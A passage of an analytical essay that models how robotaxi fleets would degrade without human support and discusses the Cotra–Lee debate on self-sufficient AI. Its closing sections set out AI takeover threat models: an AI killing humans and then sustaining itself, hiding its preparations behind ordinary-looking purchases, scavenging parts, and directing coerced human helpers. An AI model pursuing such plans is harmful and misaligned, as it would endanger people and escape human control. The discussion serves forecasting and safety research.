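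But a firm that attributes a takeover to its software may not mention what the software was dealing with. If a car misjudges a cyclist, for example, the firm may record only a planning error. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 6,584 takeovers from 2023 and found that 1,926 of them (29%) followed a wrong prediction that led to a poor driving plan. Prediction software mainly forecasts where other road users will go next, so most of these takeovers would probably not happen on roads without people. However, the reports contain only 312 distinct descriptions, so one firm's stock phrase could change the percentage a lot.

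Other people matter more when a crash follows the takeover. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examines 41 such takeovers between 2015 and 2019. It attributes 16 of them (39%) to a reckless road user and none to the car's own system.

Newer evidence comes from ordinary cars with driver assistance, which steer and control their speed while a driver supervises. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers in such cars. In 43% the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead, in 11% another vehicle cut in, and in 4% there was oncoming traffic. Road geometry featured in 9%, faint lane lines in 8% and bumps in 2%. One takeover can have several labels, so the three traffic problems cover between 43% and 58% of cases. Wang and Zhou selected cases partly for their small safety margins, which favours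 near misses with other vehicles.

### Situations that call for remote help

For moving goods, the most relevant evidence is about what stops a car from finishing its trip. Tener and Lanir (2023), in *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 14 experts when a driverless car would need remote help and counted how often each problem came up. Their detailed counts add up to 192 mentions, which can be regrouped by what would happen to each problem if people disappeared:

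| Source of trouble | Mentions | Share | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road users, police, passengers | 37 | 19% | Gone |
| Signs, signals, lane markings, traffic rules | 30 | 16% | Mostly safe to ignore |
| Stationary vehicles and roadworks | 18 | 9% | Left where they were |
| Weather, debris, animals, road damage, outdated maps | 74 | 39% | The same at first, then worse |
| The vehicle's own faults and limits | 33 | 17% | Nobody to fix them |

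Excluding the vehicle's own faults, the top two rows make up 42% of the mentions, far below the human share of serious crashes. But mentions don't measure how often something happens. An expert who names both floods and double-parked vans gives them equal weight, even if a car meets a double-parked van every day and a flood once in ten years.

Roadworks would be only partly easier. There would be no workers to injure, so driving past the cones would matter much less than it did when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes. But any trench the crew had dug would stay open, with no one to fill it in.

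The physical world also features heavily in a British catalogue of situations that a driverless shuttle might be unable to handle. For *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 safety experts at an exhibition centre in Birmingham and compiled 105 such situations. These involved eight kinds of animal, 22 kinds of object, 16 kinds of road user and two kinds of site control. The last two groups involve people and make up 18 of the 48 kinds, or 38%, although people must also have left some of the objects in the road, such as carpet rolls and delivery boxes. The interviewers asked about animals, objects, traffic and weather in turn, which partly determined the mix.

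Problems involving people may be harder than others. In 28 of the 105 situations, the shuttle would have to recognise something difficult, manoeuvre around it and make a decision about the route or the rules. Most of these involved other traffic, such as a forklift coming the wrong way. For an obstacle such as a carpet roll, the shuttle usually only has to recognise it and manoeuvre around it.

Complaints from cities suggest that driverless cars have more trouble with people than with physical hazards. Of the eleven incidents tabulated in *When Stopping Fails*, only two involved severe weather or downed wires, and most of the rest concerned traffic, police or emergency crews. But officials complain when a stopped car is in somebody's way, so a car stuck on an empty road would probably not make the list.

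Some failures have little to do with people or the road. In early April 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped all over Wuhan, including on freeways. Understanding AI describes this as an apparent shutdown of the service. Emptying the roads of people would not prevent such a shutdown, and the cars would stay stopped unless a machine could restart them.

### Driving with nobody to hurt

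An AI could drive much more slowly on an empty road and so stop in a much shorter distance. But a 240-mile freight run, roughly the distance from Dallas to Houston, would take 24 hours at 10 mph instead of four hours at 60 mph. That might be acceptable with no driver to pay and no customer waiting.

The AI could also take risks that no firm would allow today, such as nudging a branch to see whether it moves. But damage would be a minor problem only if the fleet had spare vehicles or machines that could do repairs. If the fleet lost 1% of its vehicles each month to damage that no machine could repair, half would be gone in just under six years, or in 14 months at a 5% monthly loss.

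With no people on the roads, traffic law would no longer protect anyone, so a truck could cross a solid line, mount a pavement or drive the wrong way up a freeway to get round an obstruction. Much of the help remote assistants now give is permission for moves like these. But the rules would still be in the driving software, so an AI would gain this freedom only if it could change that software.

Driverless cars could coordinate who goes first, but today's don't always do so. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a rider describes reaching a turn as another robotaxi came from the opposite side. Neither car moved, and the rider guessed that both had received the same prompt. Two cars with identical software can get stuck like this if each yields to the other.

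Computer networks handle a similar problem with random waits. If two cars each wait a random whole number of seconds from one to ten, the chance of a tie is one in ten, and the chance of three ties in a row is one in 1,000. Cars from different makers would need a shared rule, but it could be very simple.

### Abandoned cars and fallen trees

The number of cars blocking the roads would depend on how the people disappeared. If they died in a plague over several weeks, most cars would be parked at home, but if they all vanished at once, the cars being driven would be left wherever they rolled to a stop. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, about a quarter of it on interstates, which make up just over 1% of the country's roads. At an average speed of 60 mph, that works out to an average of about 30 vehicles per mile of interstate, counting both directions.

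That would be enough to obstruct a truck repeatedly, but a bulldozer could push the cars aside, since damaging them wouldn't matter. At an assumed two minutes per car, one machine would need about 120 hours to clear one side of a 240-mile interstate, and would have to do it only once.

Trees and rocks would keep falling. Suppose that something completely blocks a 240-mile route 2.4 times a year, or once a year for every 100 miles. If crews clear each blockage in six hours, the route is closed for about 14 hours a year. Without crews, the chance that it is still open after t years is:

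e^(−2.4t)

That gives 30% after six months and 9% after a year. The blockage rate is an assumption, and a truck could often take another road. But the calculation shows why clearing matters so much, since without crews a fallen tree blocks the road until it rots instead of causing a short delay.

Without road maintenance, snow would still melt, but a mountain pass might be closed all winter. Blocked drains would flood underpasses, and water freezing in cracks would widen them into potholes. Fading lane lines would matter less than they do now, because a truck alone on the road can use any part of it.

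Machines might do some of the upkeep. Norwegian airports began testing driverless snowploughs in 2018, though a runway is much simpler than a mountain road. A machine that clears fallen trees would have to handle trunks of different sizes and at different angles, sometimes tangled in power lines.

### Quiet roads in 2020

The lockdowns of 2020 show that lighter traffic doesn't necessarily make roads safer. Americans drove about 11% fewer miles that year than in 2019, yet road deaths rose by about 7%, so deaths per mile rose by about 20%. Federal researchers found more speeding and less seat belt use among the drivers who remained. A few fast drivers on an open road might be harder for a robotaxi to handle than a slow queue, though that danger would disappear if there were no human drivers left.

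Road crews, tow trucks and power stations also largely kept working during the lockdowns, so 2020 is at best a guide to the first days after people disappeared, before the lack of maintenance began to affect the roads.

Many driverless cars were off the road at the time. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the five firms with the most takeovers tested until COVID-19 arrived in early 2020 and had not returned to full capacity by the end of the year. Some machines did work through a lockdown. In February 2020, for example, the Chinese retailer JD.com used a small delivery robot to take supplies to a hospital in Wuhan. That trip was short and slow, so it is weak evidence about freight on a highway.

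Firms could get better evidence from their own records by comparing how often their vehicles request help at 3 am and 5 pm on the same streets. Darkness and drunk pedestrians would complicate the comparison, but it would show how often vehicles still need help when most of the traffic has gone and the road is still in good repair.

### When the advantage would run out

A simple model combines the immediate gain from losing the people with the slow damage from losing their upkeep. Let h be the share of today's driving trouble that people cause, and T the number of months in which the remaining trouble doubles once upkeep stops. Taking today's level as 1, the trouble after t months is:

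D(t) = (1 − h) × 2^(t/T)

Driving is as hard as before when D(t) returns to 1, which happens after:

t = T × log₂(1 / (1 − h))

Suppose that people cause 70% of the trouble and the rest doubles every six months. Both numbers are assumptions. The trouble falls to 30% of its old level at once, climbs to 60% after six months and is back to 100% after a little over ten. The table gives the break-even time in months for other assumptions:

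| Share people cause | Doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 70% | 5 | 10 | 21 | 42 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The crash records would justify the bottom row or an even higher share, but they measure harm to people, which would no longer matter. For an AI that needs to deliver goods, the 42% from the experts' mentions is a better guide, though a rough one. With a doubling time of six months, that gives less than five months of easier driving.

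Abandoned cars would shorten the advantage. If they doubled the physical trouble on the first day, the break-even time in the 70% example would fall from about ten months to four. If they raised it to more than 3.3 times its old level, the roads would never be easier. Driving slowly and ignoring traffic law would lengthen the advantage. If that halved the remaining trouble, the advantage would last about 16 months.

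The assumption of steady doubling matters most when the human share is high. If the physical trouble instead grew by its original amount every six months, the 70% example would break even after 14 months. With a human share of 90%, breaking even would take four and a half years, compared with 20 months under doubling. Real roads would follow neither curve exactly, because one storm or collapsed bridge could close a route overnight.

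All these figures also assume that machines do no upkeep. If machines could clear trees and fill potholes as fast as the damage appeared, the advantage could last indefinitely.

### Could machines keep a road open?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and copy themselves with no people left. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes for Understanding AI. Their arguments cover the whole physical economy, and so apply to road upkeep.

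Lee argues that robots may do 99% of many jobs and still need a person on the spot for the last 1%. These jobs are scattered across the world and include mining, logging and climbing telephone poles to replace cables. Clearing roads is a similar job. A machine might remove most fallen trees, but a single tree it couldn't move would block the road, and the nearest machine capable of moving it might be on the wrong side.

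Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle tasks they have never done. They could consult textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. An emptied road would suit that way of learning, because a machine that dropped a tree on an abandoned car would do no harm that mattered. It could fail many times before it succeeded, as long as it didn't wreck itself.

Lee would probably raise reliability in reply. He says a robot isn't economically viable if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Without people, the robot wouldn't have to be profitable, but it would still need a replacement motor, and the truck carrying the motor would need an open road.

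## What would happen if the people left at short notice

If the gig workers who shut Waymo's car doors left tonight, a car with a door ajar would stay where it was, even though Zoox's cars already close their own doors. So a firm can depend on people entirely by choice and still be unable to manage without them until it has designed, built and fitted a replacement.

### How long a fleet would take to switch

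A machine that could do a job in principle, or even one already on sale, is no use to a fleet that hasn't installed it. For hardware, the time to switch in months is roughly:

D + N / P

Here D is the time needed to design and test the substitute, N is the number of cars or chargers to replace, and P is the number the firm can replace each month.

Suppose Waymo had a car with powered doors ready for production, so that D was zero. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026, an increase of roughly 180 a month. At that pace, replacing 4,000 cars would take 22 months. At the pace Waymo needs to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, it would take less than four months.

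| Job | Machine substitute | Time to switch 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a dark junction is safe to cross | Software in the car | About six weeks to reduce the requests |
| Answering harder remote requests | AI models, with no published test on this job | Months, mostly for testing |
| Closing doors | Powered doors, in service at Zoox | 4 to 22 months |
| Plugging in | Battery swapping in service, wireless pads on trial | Two years or more |
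| Varied repair work | No suitable robot on sale in 2025 | Unknown |

The six weeks come from Waymo's response to the San Francisco blackout. The times for harder requests and plugging in are guesses.

All these times assume that people are still there to do the work, such as electricians to install chargers and factory workers to build cars. Once they have gone, P falls to whatever machines can make and fit unaided, which for most of this equipment is probably zero today. The fleet would therefore depend mostly on what was installed before the people left. Two years' notice might be enough for everything in the table except repair, but a day's notice would be enough for little more than parking the cars.

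### When help came late

Nobody has removed all the human support from a large fleet, but that support has sometimes fallen short for a few hours. During San Francisco's December 2025 blackout, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Suspending the service did not clear the streets. The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

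SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals that day, or 7.6% of the Waymos in the affected area. If nobody had retrieved those cars, and the same share of the remaining cars had needed retrieval each day afterwards, half would have been out of action in about nine days. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for today's cars, because Waymo has since reduced how often they request help at dark traffic signals and some of the retrieved cars had parked safely, although in a city without people the power might not come back.

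The Star reports that the Waymos that ran out of charge on 4 July 2026 stayed put for two hours. In May, a rider pressed the support button after their Waymo entered a closed freeway lane, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway by itself. Cars can evidently cope with some short absences, but neither incident lasted long enough to show what would happen after a week without human support.

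### How quickly a fleet would shrink

A simple calculation gives an idea of the longer run. In February 2026, Waymo's 3,000 cars each drove about 190 miles a day. Let m be the average number of miles a car drives before it gets stuck in a way that it can't get out of alone. If the risk is the same on every mile, the share of the fleet still running after t days is:

e^(−190t / m)

Half the fleet would be stuck for good after 0.69 × m / 190 days, where m is the average number of miles a car drives before that happens and 190 is the number of miles it drives per day. That is about 36 days if m is 10,000 miles, or about a year if m is 100,000.

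Both rates are assumptions, since robotaxi firms don't publish the actual rate. The nearest substitute is the breakdown record of human-driven trucks. CCJ's *TMC, FleetNet America update roadside repair benchmarking program* (2019) gives an average of about 10,000 miles per breakdown in 2018. By early 2021, fleets in the same programme averaged 31,638 miles between unscheduled roadside repairs, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, and the best truckload fleet reached about 60,000.

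| Miles before a car is stuck for good | Basis | Half the fleet gone after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | Zoox's stops in spring 2026, if 4% needed someone at the scene | 10 days |
| 10,000 | Assumption, close to the 2018 truck average | 36 days |
| 31,638 | Truck average, early 2021 | 4 months |
| 60,000 | Best truckload fleet, 2021 | 7 months |
| 100,000 | Assumption | 1 year |

The truck figures probably make a driverless fleet without people look more reliable than it would be. Mechanics serviced those trucks between trips, and a driver was there to handle any situation a computer couldn't. On the other hand, some trucks that needed a roadside repair could have kept driving despite the fault, and a new electric car has fewer parts that can break than a diesel truck.

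Better data should come from California. California DMV's *Reporting Requirements* (2026) includes reports of immobilised vehicles. The DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* covers how long each vehicle was stuck, what the firm tried before sending a person and how the vehicle was removed. These details would show which vehicles needed a tow and which needed only advice.

Waymo's present fleet would stop much sooner than any time in the table, because nobody would plug in the cars. At an assumed 2.5 miles per kilowatt-hour, a full 90 kilowatt-hour battery lasts 225 miles, or little more than a day of normal driving. The table applies only to a fleet that can charge itself from a working grid. Even then, all the tyres would wear out within about six months at the normal rate of driving.

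An AI in charge of such a fleet could make it last longer by driving less. If each car averages 10,000 miles before it is stranded, 3,000 cars can drive about 30 million miles in total. Waymo would use that up in seven and a half weeks, but an AI that needed only a tenth of the trips could spread it over a year and a half. Some parts age even in a parked car, so the AI could not save the miles forever.

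### What counts as self-sufficient

The same question arises for AI as a whole. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes an AI population that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes the machinery that supports it, such as chips, factories, power stations and the robots that maintain them. It would have to replace whatever wore out and, to grow, eventually mine quartz, make chips and build new power sources.

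Capable software is not enough to pass this test. Even if AI systems could run robots that repair power stations, they might not build and deploy those robots in time if the people still doing the repairs died. Cotra calls this dependence on actual deployment "a feature rather than a bug" of the definition. A robotaxi fleet whose software never needed advice would still fail if it relied on people to plug in its cars.

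Cotra expects the gap between capability and deployment in the AI industry to be short, probably no more than a couple of years, because companies will race to automate their own production. Robotaxi firms give some reason to doubt this, since they can leave a dozen small jobs to people for years without losing much money.

The AI industry may differ because it is short of chips as well as keen to cut wages. Cotra argues that demand for chips pushes manufacturers to build more factories, which automation would help them do. That is a good reason to automate a chip factory, but a weaker one to automate the tyre shop that serves its delivery trucks. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, raised the same problem about the many suppliers further up the chain. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do most of that work, so nobody would need to develop a separate machine for each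 job.

### Lee's last 1%

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years.

Lee bases much of his doubt on machines that already operate in public. Six years before the interview, he went to see Starship's pavement delivery robots at George Mason University and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Because the basic machine already worked, he suspects that reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He also recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining cases would take.

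Lee's point that someone must be on the spot for the last 1% of a job matters more for some systems than for others. A fleet of interchangeable cars could run for a long time with nobody there to do that last 1%. If machines could rescue a share s of the cars that get stuck, the fleet would last 1 / (1 − s) times as long. At the 2021 truck rate, rescuing 99% would extend the time to lose half the fleet from four months to about 31 years, if nothing else wore out.

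A supply chain is much less tolerant of faults. If an AI population depends on 100 different plants, and each has a 1% chance per year of a fault that no machine can repair, the chance that all of them are still working after a year is 37%. Lee's example of a mine in Chile is of this kind, because somebody has to be at that particular mine. Spare plants and stockpiles would improve the odds, but somebody has to build them beforehand.

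Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in workers' heads. Cotra replies that firms will have trained AI systems in those skills by then because doing so is profitable, and that the systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

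Cotra and Lee also disagree about robots' bodies. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because their software is weak, so better AI could make good use of bodies that factories already produce. Lee thinks robot hands are still far behind human hands and that the robots wear out too fast.

If factories make 10,000 adequate humanoids this year and double their output every year, they will have made 10 million in ten years and 100 million in a little over thirteen. That is compatible with Cotra's forecast if 10 million are enough and today's bodies are already adequate, but not if engineers need another ten years to design a suitable body.

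Durability matters just as much. Keeping 10 million robots at work takes 2 million new ones a year if each lasts five years, but 520 million a year if each lasts a week. Repairs would reduce the number of new robots needed, but working robots would have to do them.

### An AI that kills people too early

The time an AI would need to replace human workers matters in the debate on AI takeover because an AI that killed everyone too soon might destroy itself. A post at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made this argument in reply to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing to a powerful AI with everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The post points out that people run the power grid and make AI chips, which last only about five to seven years.

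The post describes several ways round this. A very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself, but relying on untested skills would put its future at risk. It could test them first, but people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would detect that it was lying about its goals. It could persuade or force the necessary workers to cooperate, but there are many of them, spread all over the world. If it had no long-term goals, it might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to kill everyone.

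Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment at AI Impacts that the post did not try to think the problem through from the AI's side. He asked how a person with ordinary influence, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, could prepare in advance to help an AI keep running without humans. For a driverless fleet, such a person could order automatic chargers, stockpile tyres or choose cars with powered doors. Each purchase would look like ordinary business, though the test of whether an AI can make chips may be hard to hide.

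Elsewhere Byrnes imagined a much smaller start, with one human-level AI on a chip, a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots would scavenge chips and panels from houses and data centres, and use spare parts to build more robots. The AI could make do with crude tools, including a chipmaking method that is too slow for today's industry but needs simpler machines. A critic replied that the power grid would fail within days or weeks, but conceded that the AI could slowly rebuild if its solar panels worked without the grid.

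Scavenging changes what the decay calculation implies, because a fleet that has lost half its cars still has their batteries, motors and computers, scattered along the roads. An AI with robots good enough to strip these cars would have a large supply of parts, and would only need to keep a few trucks running until it learned to make new ones. But it might be unable to recover if its first few robots broke before they had built or repaired others.

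Commenters on the forum copy of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, added that an AI able to kill everyone would probably foresee the problem and might keep some people alive for generations. One commenter worried more about a less capable system that does enormous damage without thinking ahead and only later finds that nobody is left to maintain it. An AI's dependence on people would not protect them if the AI failed to take that dependence into account.

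### People directed by AI

An AI could also take control while people still did much of the physical work. Cotra therefore suggests a weaker milestone, in which people with cameras on their heads and earpieces carry out an AI's instructions and need no special skills. She asked Lee whether a thousand such people might be enough. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are so widely scattered. He agreed that this stage could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

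Robotaxi firms already use a mild version of this arrangement when an app sends a gig worker to shut a car door. A few people could keep a fleet going for some time. If 70 depot workers can look after 250 cars, as in the earlier cost example, about 1,100 could look after 4,000. But those workers rely on people who make tyres, run power stations and grow food, which is why Lee's number is much larger.

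The number of people an AI needs matters for safety as well as for forecasting. An AI that needs tens of millions of people needs most of an economy to cooperate, but Cotra points out that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for a clearly self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place.

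### What each would watch for

Cotra would track the quality of robot hands and how many humanoid robots factories make. She would like to know whether nobody knows how to build an excellent hand, or whether someone could build one for $100 million, which would suggest that cost is the obstacle. If general-purpose robot software made no progress over the next few years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She also wants a detailed count of the people who support today's AI systems, which she guesses is in the tens of millions, and would track how fast it fell.

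Lee would look at the price and durability of humanoids as well as their number. Cheap, reliable humanoids with clumsy hands could change his mind, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs to suit the robots. He would be less impressed by more single-purpose robots, because he expects firms to pair these with a person who carries parts, makes repairs or unloads the self-driving truck.

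A robotaxi depot could provide early evidence for either view. If it buys one machine for charging and another for inspecting tyres but keeps a crew for everything else, that would favour Lee's forecast, though Cotra would still count each new machine as progress. The depot might instead buy robots that can plug in a car, clean it and then learn to change a wheel. Lee says such generally useful robots could bring automation to 100% after a decade or so.
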